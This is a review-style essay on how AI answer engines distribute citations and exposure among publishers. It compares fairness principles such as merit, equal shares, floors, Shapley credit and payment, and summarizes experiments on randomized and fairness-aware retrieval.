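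A good source doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Xu and colleagues found that 2.7% of the claims in overviews contradicted a page that the overview cited. Aral and colleagues describe a Google AI answer that attributed higher risks of infection and bleeding to women who had had an abortion. The study it referred to had found those risks in women who decided against one. Someone who opened the study could have noticed the mistake, but few people click on citations. Links may even make readers less careful. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which adding references increased people's trust in AI answers, even when the references were wrong or invented.

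### Narrower views and shared errors

A single answer could leave readers with a narrower picture of a subject. Aral and colleagues found less varied text in overviews than in ordinary search results. They also cite experiments in which people who searched with a language model asked for and read a narrower range of views. An opinionated model also tended to strengthen the opinions people already held.

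*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a field experiment at the *Washington Post*. The experiment included 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website in October and early November 2024. Some saw only ordinary results, while others also saw an AI answer that cited up to five *Post* articles. The researchers measured which topics readers encountered in the answers and in the articles they opened.

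| | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Share of all reading on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% |
| Readers who encountered widely read topics | 37% | 55% |

Readers with AI answers encountered more topics and also had more information in common. This is possible because a single answer can summarize a widely read story and several less popular ones. These readers also opened 6% more articles in total because they searched more often.

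The benefit depends on people reading the answers, because Lee and colleagues counted every displayed answer as information consumed. When they counted only opened articles, 35.1% of readers with AI answers encountered widely read topics, compared with 36.9% of readers without them, and individual readers' attention was no less concentrated than before. All the information came from one newspaper. The experiment shows that AI answers can broaden the range of topics people see, but on the open web an engine could do that while drawing on the same few publishers for every topic.

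When many readers depend on a few publishers, one error can mislead all of them at once, a risk that average quality doesn't measure. Suppose 1,000 people look up the same facts. If each uses a different, independent source that is wrong 5% of the time, about 50 people are misled on a typical question. If they all use one source that is wrong 3% of the time, the average falls to 30, but all 1,000 are misled on three questions out of 100 and nobody is misled on the rest. When the shared source is wrong, readers can't discover the error by comparing answers with one another.

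An answer engine can reduce the risk of spreading false beliefs by comparing independent sources, but citing several pages isn't enough if they all repeat the same report. Researchers haven't tested whether AI search has made false beliefs more widely shared. They would have to ask many people about the same facts and check whether users of the same engine make the same mistakes more often than people who use ordinary search.

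## By what principle should exposure be shared out?

Answer engines reduce the number of visitors publishers get, but we still need a principle for deciding who should get the citations that remain. Some proposed rules are based only on the reader's interests. Others are based on each source's own claim to exposure, the public interest, or the engine owner's freedom to choose. *Analyzing 'Near Me' Services* (2020), which examines searches for nearby businesses, names four possible norms for distributing exposure (equity, equality, power and need) and settles on merit.

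To compare the main rules, suppose 100 people ask about running shoes and the engine cites one page in each answer. It can choose among four pages with merits of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where merit is the probability that the page gives a reader a useful answer.

| Rule | A (0.4) | B (0.3) | C (0.2) | D (0.1) | Readers with a useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best page only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
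| In proportion to merit | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| At least 15 each, the rest by merit | 31 | 27 | 23 | 19 | 27 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In the third row, the four guaranteed shares use up 60 citations, and the other 40 are divided according to merit. The last column probably overstates what readers lose, because most real answers cite several pages.

### Serving only the reader

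One view is that no page has a right to an audience. Grimmelmann (2011), in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, defends a version of this view against "search neutrality", the idea that the law should make search engines treat websites even-handedly. Grimmelmann argues that treating all sites equally makes no sense, because people use search engines to tell sites apart. Owners of poor websites would also complain of unfair treatment whenever a better site outranked theirs.

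In *Shaping the Web*, the classic case on the other side, Introna and Nissenbaum (2000) argue that search engines systematically favour some types of site over others, contrary to the ideals that won the web its support. They doubt that the market can correct this. According to Granka's (2010) summary in *The Politics of Search*, they think online information is too important to leave to market forces alone, because those forces would make it cater to mass tastes.

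A reader-only rule can meet much of this objection. Someone with wide feet needs a page about wide shoes, whatever most people prefer. Future readers count too. If A's rivals close because nobody cites them, A's owner has less reason to improve the page. The engine also has to estimate merit, and if it always cites A, it may never detect that C has become better. So a reader-only rule would probably still give B, C and D some citations. How many depends on how much future readers would gain, and there is little evidence on that.

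But under the rule, sources have no claim of their own to exposure. If two authors do equally good work, the engine may always cite the same one, since readers lose nothing. Anyone who finds that unfair needs a principle based on the interests of sources as well as readers.

### Equal or proportional shares

*FaiRIR* (2022), which studies the "related items" that online platforms recommend, starts from equal exposure and accepts a difference in merit as a reason to depart from it. Anyone who wants unequal shares therefore has to justify them. Kim and Diaz's useful-or-not labels also lead to equal shares. If all four shoe pages count as useful, each gets 25 citations.

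Equal shares are attractive when merit scores are too noisy to distinguish 0.3 from 0.2. But the engine still needs a minimum merit for citing a page, and a small change in that minimum has a large effect. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.15, D drops from 25 citations to none and the others rise to about 33 each.

Crowding is a bigger problem on the web. If 96 machine-written pages also pass the threshold, each of the 100 pages gets one citation, including the page whose author ran in the shoes. The engine could count first-hand testing as part of merit, but then it would be making the fine distinctions that equal shares were meant to avoid.

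Proportional shares give every source a reason to improve. If C's merit rises from 0.2 to 0.3, its share rises from 20 citations to 27. Under the best-only rule, C would gain nothing until it overtook A. Proportional shares also give a source with slightly more merit only slightly more citations.

However, the right proportions depend on the scale used for merit. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) describes a general version of the rule, in which each application chooses a function to convert relevance into merit. If that function squares the scores, the shares change from 40/30/20/10 to about 53/30/13/3. Both splits are "proportional to merit", and we can't determine from relevance scores alone which is right. The best approach is to choose the function openly and make it steeper when a poor answer would do more harm.

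*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* also shows that proportional exposure can give one source reason to envy another. For example, 100 trail runners and 100 road runners might each search once. Page X would satisfy 80 trail runners and 60 road runners, and page Y would satisfy 90 and 50. The pages have equal total merit, so each deserves 100 appearances. The engine serves readers best by showing Y to all the trail runners and X to all the road runners. Y then satisfies 90 readers and X only 60, although X would have satisfied 80 in Y's place.

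The paper therefore focuses on impact, the benefit a source gets from being shown, rather than exposure. Impact is as hard for an engine to observe as a publisher's income.

### Floors and shares for groups

Max-min fairness, which *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* lists alongside proportional exposure and group parity, gives priority to the worst-off providers. It would split the 100 citations into 25 for each source, since any other split leaves at least one source with fewer. A guaranteed minimum is a milder version. Compared with proportional shares, the floor of 15 moves nine citations from A to D and three from B to C, and three fewer readers get a useful answer.

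The argument for a floor is that some losses are hard to reverse, since a small site that closes can't return as soon as it is needed. But a floor on citations may be too weak to keep a site open. At the 1% click rate in Pew's data, 100 answers would bring about one visit across all the cited sites, and D's guaranteed 15 citations would bring 0.15 of a visit.

*Equity vs. Equality* (2026) instead measures what each provider gains from a ranking, using weights that can differ between providers. A platform could then make sure that the expected revenue of certain disadvantaged providers isn't too low. The paper notes that the same method could promise higher returns to merchants who pay higher promotional fees, so it could favor either providers in need or those with bargaining power, depending on who negotiates the weights.

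Floors also become impossible to meet when there are too many pages. With 100 citations to share out, an engine can't give seven pages at least 15 each, because that would take 105. It can avoid this by guaranteeing a share to a group, such as small publishers, rather than to every page.

Sharing exposure between groups of sources requires a target for each group. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) considers three: an equal share for each group, the group's share of all items, and its share of the relevant items. Suppose local newspapers publish 5% of the pages in an index but 30% of the pages relevant to a question about a flood. If all other sources form a second group, local newspapers would get 50 of every 100 citations under the first target, 5 under the second and 30 under the third.

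Sharing exposure in proportion to each group's relevant pages is the easiest of these principles to defend to a reader, because it rewards the local papers for covering the flood. But past exclusion may have reduced the number of relevant pages a group could afford to produce. Equal group shares address that history but can produce odd results among individual pages. Suppose A and B belong to large publishers, C and D belong to small ones, and each group's 50 citations are divided according to merit. A, B, C and D then get about 29, 21, 33 and 17 citations, so C gets more than A despite having half A's merit.

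Supporters of group shares could reply that the scores are wrong, perhaps because the model underrates unfamiliar names. If so, correcting the scores would target the underrated pages more precisely than a group share would. A group share is a reasonable fallback when nobody can measure the bias page by page.

### Credit for what a source adds

A merit score rates each page separately, but a page's value also depends on what the other pages provide. A page with the only photograph of a shoe's worn-out sole may add more than a better-written page that repeats what other pages say.

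The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides credit by contribution. Imagine the sources arriving one at a time, each adding something to the value of the answer. A source's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders of arrival:

credit(i) = average over all orders of [value after i arrives − value before i arrives]

For example, an answer might be worth 60 points if it draws on page A alone, 40 if it draws on page B alone, and 80 if it draws on both. If A arrives first, it adds 60 and B adds 20. If B arrives first, it adds 40 and A adds 40. Averaged over the two orders, A adds 50 and B adds 30, which add up to 80.

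The case for this method is a mathematical result showing that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the credits add up to the total value, interchangeable sources get equal credit, a source that never adds anything gets none, and credits from separate tasks can be added together. The usual difficulty is the amount of computation required. Six sources form 64 possible combinations, including the empty one, and calculating the credits directly means having a language model write and grade an answer for each.

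Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, avoid this repetition. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of any set of sources is then

value = Σ weight(point) × best support score for that point among the sources in the set

Because only the best score counts for each point, sorting the scores is enough to find the exact Shapley values. Suppose three sources support a point with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. All three cover the first 0.3, so they get 0.1 each. The two stronger sources split the next 0.3 equally, and the strongest gets all of the last 0.3. The credits are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.55, which add up to 0.9.

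Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three public datasets, each with six candidate sources. Two people had agreed on which sources were relevant. On the MuSiQUE dataset, the sources it credited most had an average overlap of 0.88 with the relevant ones, where 1 is a perfect match. MaxShapley used 5.4% as much text processing as the full calculation. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, needed about 15 times as much as MaxShapley for similar accuracy.

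MaxShapley's ranking of the sources agreed strongly with the full calculation's on two datasets and moderately on MS MARCO, the messiest of the three. The full calculation is an imperfect standard, though, because it relies on a model's grades for whole answers, and two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

These tests show that MaxShapley can identify relevant sources with little compute, but not that a 60/40 split between two relevant sources is right, since the annotators only marked sources as relevant or not. Like the entailment measures, MaxShapley scores how well a source supports the answer rather than how much the source influenced it.

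In the 100-citation case, credit by contribution depends on how much the pages overlap. If each page supports a different, equally important point, and its merit is used as its support score, the split is 40/30/20/10, the same as proportional shares. If all four pages support the same point, the split becomes about 52/27/15/6, so overlap hurts the weaker pages most, proportionally.

A deeper objection to crediting sources by contribution is that a page can contribute only if it reaches the model. If top-k truncation removes a page, its contribution is zero, however useful it would have been. Crediting by contribution can therefore divide rewards fairly among the selected sources even when the selection itself is unfair.

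### Originals and copies

If a second site copies an original report exactly, the two pages are interchangeable, and the Shapley value gives each half the credit. With nine copies, the original gets a tenth. The Shapley value must give interchangeable sources equal credit, so calculating it more accurately can't fix this. To reward the original, the rule needs information about who published first.

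In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) measured how many publishers carry the same fact or comment in real news. They took 1,974 queries about the war between the United States and Iran from one hour on 28 June 2026 and collected the articles a search engine retrieved for them. A language model split the articles into single facts and comments, then grouped identical ones. On average, 35.1 publishers carried each news fact that the answers cited, compared with 5.6 for each comment.

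They then compared three ways to divide the credit. One splits the credit for each item equally among everyone who published it, and another gives it all to the first publisher. The third, the "completer" rule, treats an answer as worthless unless it is complete, so it mainly rewards publishers whose material nobody else has. All three are Shapley values, but each defines the value of a set of sources differently.

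| | Equal split | First publisher | Completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of established news organizations | 41.9% | 46.3–49.6% | 49.6% |
| Share of the ten highest-paid publishers | 23.2% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.748 | 0.885 | 0.844 |
| Publishers paid nothing | 0% | 34.6% | 12.3% |

Rewarding the first publisher directs more money to organizations that employ reporters, but it concentrates payments and leaves a third of the contributing publishers with nothing. One established outlet's share rose from 0.62% under the equal split to 4.70%, probably because many others had repeated its facts. So supporting original reporting can conflict with supporting small publishers.

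The first-publisher rule also depends on accurate timestamps. A specialized information site rose from 95th place to 4th, probably because its recorded times were too early. Publishing first doesn't prove that an outlet discovered the fact, since two newsrooms may work on a story independently and publish an hour apart. A worse flaw in the completer rule is that a publisher can gain by wording a common fact so unusually that the system fails to match it with other versions.

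An engine that examines only the articles it retrieved for one question will miss most copies. Within those sets, 86.2% of the cited items seemed to have a single publisher, and all the rules gave established outlets almost the same share. MaxShapley considers only retrieved sources, so if the engine retrieves a copy but not the original, the copy gets all the credit. Fixing this requires a shared index of who published what and when. Mobius and colleagues built one for a single news story that had unusually heavy coverage, so there may be less copying on typical subjects.

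Repetition can be useful. Two independent tests that find the same fault in a shoe are more convincing than one. Patel and colleagues show how to reward this by letting a second source add value. If it adds half as much as the first, a point with two sources is worth 1.5 instead of 1, and each source gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. They warn that this would also reward copies unless the engine removes them first.

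### Can payment replace exposure?

Much of this work on credit is about money rather than citations. If the two were separate, an engine could cite the pages that serve the reader best and pay every source that contributed. Under Mobius and colleagues' index, a publisher could earn money for a fact even when the engine had retrieved someone else's article about it.

Several companies already run such schemes. Cloudflare and Amazon let publishers charge AI crawlers for access but leave the price to the publishers. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays for "delivered value", with the Associated Press, Condé Nast and Vox Media among its first partners, though it didn't specify how to calculate that value. (Several of Mobius's co-authors work at Microsoft, as does Mobius.)

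Payment can replace exposure when a source mainly wants income, the engine can identify and pay its owner, and the amount covers the loss. A site that depends on advertising meets the first condition. Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that the first ordinary result loses about 107 visits per 1,000 searches on net. At Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's advertising rates, replacing the income from those visits would cost roughly $1 to $3.30, if each visitor views one page. Mobius and colleagues studied only how to divide a pool of money, so their results don't show whether the pool would be large enough.

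Paying millions of small sites would also be difficult. Patel and colleagues think direct payment may be feasible in fields with few providers, such as academic publishing or news. They also suggest showing a source's advertisements beside the answer, in proportion to the source's credit. This would fit the existing advertising business better than direct payment, though the advertisements might work less well than on the source's own page.

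A payment rule could also change which sources an engine uses. If the engine's owner has to pay for each page, the owner has a reason to prefer free pages, including machine-written ones. A fixed budget avoids this, because the owner pays the same total whichever sources the engine uses.

Money is a poor substitute for exposure when a source wants readers. A health charity wants people to read its advice, a campaign group wants to persuade them, and a volunteer encyclopedia recruits new editors from its visitors. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions needs people to get to know it. Readers also need links even if sources are paid, because they can't check an answer against a source they can't see.

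### Diversity for the public's sake

Paying publishers may keep them in business without widening what anyone reads. Supporters of exposure diversity care about the mix of content that people encounter, because they think a democracy needs citizens who know more than one view. This principle doesn't entitle any particular source to exposure. If D repeats what A has already written, citing D doesn't make the mix more diverse.

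Diversity has no agreed definition, so *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) starts with what diversity is for. It describes three views of democracy, which would lead to different answers to questions such as whether a city should limit rents.

If the aim is individual autonomy, the engine should offer readers more options and let them adjust the selection. It succeeds if readers are satisfied and aware of their choices. On a deliberative view, the aim is reasoned debate, so the answer should present the main opposing arguments together. On an adversarial view, the aim is to challenge powerful interests, so the answer should give space to groups that public debate tends to ignore, even if that makes it less balanced.

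Opponents see a risk of paternalism in every principle but the first. Grimmelmann, quoted in Goldman's *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"* (2011), argues that anyone who wants Google to steer people towards views unlike their own has, in effect, "gone back to asserting the objective correctness of search results". Helberger and colleagues also see a tension between nudging people towards diverse content and respecting their autonomy.

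The objection is weaker for answer engines than for lists of links. A reader can skip unwanted links in a list, but a single written answer contains only the views the engine included. If it leaves out the main argument against rent limits, the reader may not know there was a choice to make. Showing a real disagreement among good sources therefore supports the reader's autonomy. Deliberately promoting neglected views is harder to justify on those grounds.

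Aral and colleagues propose that platforms adopt diversity quotas for reliable sources, with separate goals for each topic, so that answers rely less on the same few sites. For public health, civic information and emergencies, they suggest a "link-out floor", a minimum number of diverse source links that readers can see without scrolling. They also propose a fast-track appeal for cases where an engine systematically under-cites authoritative sources.

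A quota that counts websites could easily miss its purpose, because an engine could cite 20 outlets that all carry the same wire story, as the copying figures for the Iran war show. A quota for viewpoints would serve that purpose better, but someone would have to decide which viewpoints exist and which sources are reliable. Counting independent origins, such as separate tests or separate reporting, would be a more neutral compromise, although it would need the same kind of index as the first-publisher rule.

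### Non-discrimination and the freedom to edit

A more modest rule lets the engine rank sources in any way that doesn't favour some for reasons unrelated to the reader's interests, such as who owns them. All four splits of the 100 citations could comply with this rule. The engine would break it if A's share fell because A's owner stopped buying advertisements.

This rule needs no agreed measure of merit, and auditors can test parts of it by changing one trait and holding the rest fixed. It also holds companies to their own statements. For example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results in a neutral way, according to *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023).

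Grimmelmann found eight meanings of neutrality in the debate about search engines and rejected all of them. A demand for relevance, for example, is too vague for regulators to enforce. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, complained that Google ranked it low, and its supporters pointed out that other search engines ranked it higher. Grimmelmann replied that the other search engines might have been wrong.

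That reply is a valid objection to using a rival's ranking as proof, but not to every test. If an auditor changes only the name of a page's owner and the engine then chooses the page less often, a difference of opinion about the content can't explain the drop. The name may still be a legitimate clue to quality, so the test is most convincing when the engine can assess quality directly. The Technium, a technology blog, quotes Grimmelmann as calling disclosure of commercial relationships that affect ranking "a standard, sensible policy response", though not a neutrality principle.

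Non-discrimination does little for C and D, because a rule that favours well-known sites can apply equally to everyone and still give C and D no exposure. The principle is therefore best understood as a minimum that could accompany any of the others.

At the other extreme, the engine's owner may claim a newspaper editor's freedom to choose sources. Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* describes two common theories of search engines, one treating them as neutral conduits for websites' speech and the other as editors with opinions of their own. Grimmelmann thinks both theories treat users as passive, and prefers to see the engine as an advisor that helps people reach their own goals. An advisor needs room for judgement, but it seems to follow that this judgement should serve the user rather than the owner's other businesses.

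The best practical argument for editorial freedom is that it lets engines differ. Granka, who worked at Google when the article appeared, points out that if every engine used the same algorithm, a site that ranked low in one would rank low in all. Audits find little overlap between engines' sources, so a page that one engine ignores may do well in another. Manne and Wright add that critics of search bias should show that it results from a market failure or causes significant harm before they propose remedies.

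An engine's freedom to edit is less reassuring when a few engines have most of the readers, or when readers can't tell what an answer left out. Granka describes clicks as votes that let searchers help shape the rankings. Few people click on anything in an AI answer, so the company behind it gets far fewer of these votes and learns less about which sources readers would have preferred.

Introna and Nissenbaum proposed public oversight and disclosure of ranking algorithms. Granka replied that full disclosure would help spammers more than honest site owners and would make engines more alike. This is a strong argument against publishing the exact formula, but engines could still give a source the reasons for its exclusion and a way to appeal. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) observes that most research on fair ranking concerns the final distribution rather than the fairness of the process. A fair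 process would be especially valuable here because people are unlikely to agree on the right distribution.

### Medical and safety questions

Sharing exposure usually means that some readers get a slightly worse page so that other sources are shown too. That may be acceptable when the question is about running shoes. But if 100 people ask how much of a painkiller is safe for a child, proportional shares would send ten of them to the page with a merit of 0.1. That page's answer could be dangerous, and giving other parents a good answer wouldn't make up for it.

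*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) notes that fairness usually has to be averaged over many rankings, but that some uses, such as ranking job candidates, may require every ranking to be fair. Similarly, every answer to a medical question should be safe. The engine should therefore set a strict quality threshold and share exposure only among the pages that pass it. If only A passes, A should get all 100 citations. If several pages pass, rotating citations among them does readers little harm, and citing more than one independent source can help readers catch an error.

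Merit also has to account for possible harm. *FaiRIR* gives the example of YouTube, which reduced the exposure of some videos after critics accused its recommendations of leading people to extremist content. Being popular and relevant to the viewer was not enough to justify those videos' exposure.

Deciding who sets the threshold is the difficult part. Official health bodies are an obvious choice, but their advice can be wrong or out of date, and a specialist clinic or patient group may notice a problem first. An appeal process like the one Aral and colleagues propose could help if it were also open to qualified sources outside government.

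Engine owners already seem to apply special rules to some health topics without announcing them. Aral and colleagues found that Google gave AI answers to 1% of a set of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% of the same set in 2025. They interpret this as a policy change, though they can't observe Google's decisions directly. AI answers showed references for only 50% of the Covid queries, compared with 92% for other queries, so readers often had no source to check on a subject where a mistake could harm them.

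## Can exposure be spread without making answers worse?

An engine can spread exposure by randomly choosing which documents to give its model, with better odds for higher-scoring documents. In the main experiment on this method, answers stayed about as good when the choice was moderately random but got clearly worse when exposure was almost equal. The experiment used small, old models, and there seems to be no published test on a live answer engine.

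### How the draw works

The usual method is the same Plackett-Luce sampling as for ranked lists. The version that Kim and Diaz use works like this:

1. Rescale the retrieval scores for the query so that the lowest is 1 and the highest is 2.
2. Raise each rescaled score, s, to a power α.
3. Draw one page, where each page's chance is e^(s^α) divided by the sum of that quantity over all the pages still available.
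4. Remove that page and draw again, until the model has its k documents.

In the running-shoe example, pages A to D are equally useful, but the retriever might still give them rescaled scores of 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1. If the model reads two pages, α changes each page's chance of being one of them as follows:

| α | A | B | C | D | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
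| 1 | 66% | 58% | 46% | 30% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 90% | 72% | 29% | 9% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 1.99 |

At α = 0 the scores don't matter, and at α = 4 the order is practically fixed. But in Kim and Diaz's data, α = 4 usually still left a fair amount of randomness, and the order often became fixed only at 8. The same α can therefore leave different amounts of randomness for different queries, so an engine should check the resulting disparity instead of relying on one setting.

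A faster version avoids the repeated draws. For each page, the engine picks a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(−ln U), and adds the result to s^α. It then sorts the pages by these totals, from highest to lowest. Any given order is as likely as it would be if the engine drew the pages one by one. With α = 1 and random numbers of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the totals for A to D are 1.81, 2.17, 3.00 and 1.67, so the model reads C and B. A live engine needs only one sort per question, which adds very little delay.

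Plackett-Luce sampling also works with modern retrievers. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* (2026) uses it to train one, though not for fairness. That paper divides the scores by a temperature, also called α, so a higher α there makes the order more random.

In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) proposed randomizing part of a search engine's ranking to give new pages a chance against popular ones. The engine keeps the top result or results in place, then fills each remaining position by a weighted coin toss between the next most popular page and a random page from a pool of little-known ones. They tested a simpler version on a joke website with 962 volunteers over 45 days. Placing new jokes just below rank 20 raised the share of "funny" votes by about 60% compared with ranking strictly by popularity.

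The gain came from discovering good new jokes through people's votes. An answer engine gets few clicks to learn from, and a page at rank 21 gets no exposure if the model reads only five pages. The engine would have to reserve one of the five places for a little-known page and find another way to judge whether that page helped.

### What happened to answer quality

Kim and Diaz tested twelve systems, each pairing one of three retrievers with one of four language models, on the seven tasks of LaMP, a benchmark for personalized answers. They set α to 1, 2, 4 and 8, drew 100 rankings for each question and gave the model five documents each time. They then grouped the results by disparity and compared them with results from the same systems using a fixed ranking.

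They publish detailed figures for two tasks, a classification task based on academic papers and a writing task based on news articles. With a fixed ranking, the twelve systems' quality scores averaged 0.54 and 0.31 on these tasks. The table shows the average change, and how many systems did at least as well as before:

| Disparity (0 = most even, 1 = fixed order) | Classification: change | Systems no worse | Writing: change | Systems no worse |
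|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | −0.13 | 0 of 12 | −0.09 | 0 of 12 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.08 | 3 of 12 | +0.02 | 8 of 12 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.02 | 5 of 12 | +0.02 | 11 of 12 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | +0.01 | 9 of 12 | +0.01 | 12 of 12 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.00 | 8 of 12 | +0.02 | 12 of 12 |

Every system did worse on both tasks when exposure was almost equal, but with a little randomness in the ranking, quality held steady or rose slightly. Kim and Diaz suggest that a fixed ranking may keep giving the model the same distracting documents, and that shuffling sometimes replaces them with useful ones or moves useful ones to a better position.

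The evidence that randomness improves answers is weaker than the evidence that moderate amounts do little harm. Of the 96 comparisons outside the most even band, ten show a statistically significant gain and one a significant loss. One small model's score fell from 0.29 to about zero, but the drop was not significant, which suggests that some bands contain very few questions. The tests were also unpaired, and different questions can fall into different bands, so some of the gains may come from easier questions.

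Spreading exposure could worsen answers more in a commercial engine. In this experiment the trade-off was steeper for the retrievers that ranked documents better, presumably because they had more quality to lose. Random selection also did less harm in these tasks than it would on the web. So many of the news documents were useful that a random draw of five would include one or two useful ones, whereas five random pages from the whole web would almost never include any. An engine would therefore have to draw only from pages that had already passed a relevance check.

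Fairer retrieval usually led to fairer attribution, but the models also used fewer of the documents they received, which by itself lowers disparity. When most of the documents were only slightly useful, the models relied on a few good ones, which could make attribution less even than retrieval.

The experiment used Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, language models far weaker than any in a 2026 answer engine. Its documents came from users' own activity on a platform, not from publishers competing on the open web. The results therefore support trying moderate randomness, but a company can't use them to predict how much worse its own answers would get.

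### Evidence from newer models

*What Should I Cite?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how weaker documents affect newer models. It tested how well GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could predict which papers an academic text would cite as more noise was added to the retrieved documents.

| Quality of the predicted list (NDCG, a normalized form of DCG) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.263 | 0.187 |
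| Retrieval, no noise | 0.324 | 0.296 |
| 20% noise | 0.302 | 0.257 |
| 80% noise | 0.270 | 0.177 |

At 20% noise, GPT-5's score fell by 7% and Claude's by 13%. Rotating equally useful pages should lower scores less, because the replacements aren't noise. But if an engine overestimates how useful the replacements are, its answers can get worse in the same way, and the size of the drop differs between models.

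The effect of choosing more varied documents also depends on the search results. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that choose documents unlike those already selected. These methods made answers worse when the search results contained few near-duplicates, but helped when near-duplicates were common and the question needed several pieces of evidence. For example, one question needed the articles "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Ordinary retrieval filled all five places with Birthday Honours lists from different years, while a method that penalized near-duplicates found both articles.

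Brouillette and colleagues therefore diversify only when the top k contain fewer distinct documents than the question needs. An engine can check the number of distinct documents using the numerical representations it already uses for search. This suggests that an engine could start spreading exposure by replacing repeated documents. If four of the five documents repeat one another, the engine can give three of those places to other pages with almost no loss in answer quality. But the rule picks the same distinct pages every time, so an engine would still have to rotate pages of equal merit.

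Better ranking models won't spread exposure by themselves. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) compared rerankers that reason step by step with ones that don't. Reranking could improve relevance, but it left the balance of exposure between groups roughly unchanged, and every reranker that scored documents one at a time made it worse.

### Enforcing a balance between groups

Random draws may not help a group of sources that the retriever consistently scores too low. In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to name notable people in 48 fields, using Wikipedia biographies of 2,400 women and 2,400 men. The study compared four ways of choosing five documents, with 80 trials of each.

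| Method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | People correctly cited from the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Plackett-Luce draw | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| About half the places for each gender | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Random draw, corrected towards equal exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

The plain random draw didn't help women, because it used the same skewed scores as the ordinary ranking. Reserving places more than doubled their exposure without lowering the quality measure. Women still got 29% of the exposure, probably because their biographies tended to be in the lower places. With logarithmic position weights, the fourth and fifth of five places together get only 28% of the exposure.

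The last method tracks each gender's share as it fills the list and adjusts the odds for the next draw. It brought exposure close to equal, but the share of people correctly cited fell sharply. Tikoo attributes this to less relevant documents moving up the list. The study is small, and its quality measure only checks whether the model cited people from the supplied documents, not whether they were good examples. Still, two methods with the same aim had very different effects on correct citation, so the choice of method matters as well as the target.

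In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) tried to balance the answers instead of the sources' exposure. They used questions with two equally acceptable answers, such as a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of animal farming. They measured political bias as the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, and gender bias as the share of answers naming women minus the share naming men. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

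They first varied which side's document appeared at each position and recorded how the answers changed. This gave them a simple formula:

answer bias = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + the model's own bias

where E is the average leaning of the documents at a position and w is how strongly that position affects the answer. An algorithm called FARO then looks for the most relevant set of documents that should keep the bias between −0.1 and 0.1. It does this by adding a bonus or penalty to each document's relevance score, depending on its side and position, and trying 81 sizes of adjustment.

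With five documents, the results were:

| Model | Political bias, before → after | Relevance kept | Gender bias, before → after | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 → 0.04 | 99.9% | −0.66 → −0.13 | 98.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 → −0.13 | 100% | −0.42 → −0.25 | 97.2% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.37 → 0.08 | 89.3% | −0.50 → −0.15 | 91.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 → −0.04 | 87.7% | −0.48 → −0.09 | 95.3% |

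The measured bias stayed within the target in 17 of 24 cases when the runs with two and three documents are included. Choosing documents for 200 political questions took about 0.3 seconds, so computing time is no obstacle at this scale.

"Relevance kept" compares the chosen documents with the best five and worst five of 20 candidates. It doesn't measure whether the answers were good, and these questions had no correct answer to check against. The method also returns one fixed selection per question, so it could balance left and right while always using the same two publishers.

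The position weights show that, on political questions, Llama and Gemma relied more on documents near the start of their input, while Qwen used all positions more evenly. To make exposure fairer, an engine whose model favors early documents should therefore also shuffle the order of the pages it selects.

### Do neglected groups get worse answers?

If an engine neglects sources about small towns, its answers about small towns might be worse. Spreading exposure would then help readers as well as publishers. Dehghan and McDonald tested for this link by having Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write Wikipedia-style articles and titles about cities, geography and military history. They grouped the subjects by popularity, age of the topic, age of the article and first letter, and compared each output with the real article or title.

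Retrieval improved the average score with every retriever, but it often widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. For geography articles written by Gemma, the gap between popularity groups was 8.3 points without retrieval and 20.8 with BM25, a retriever that matches words. Dehghan and McDonald conclude that retrieval mostly widens such gaps.

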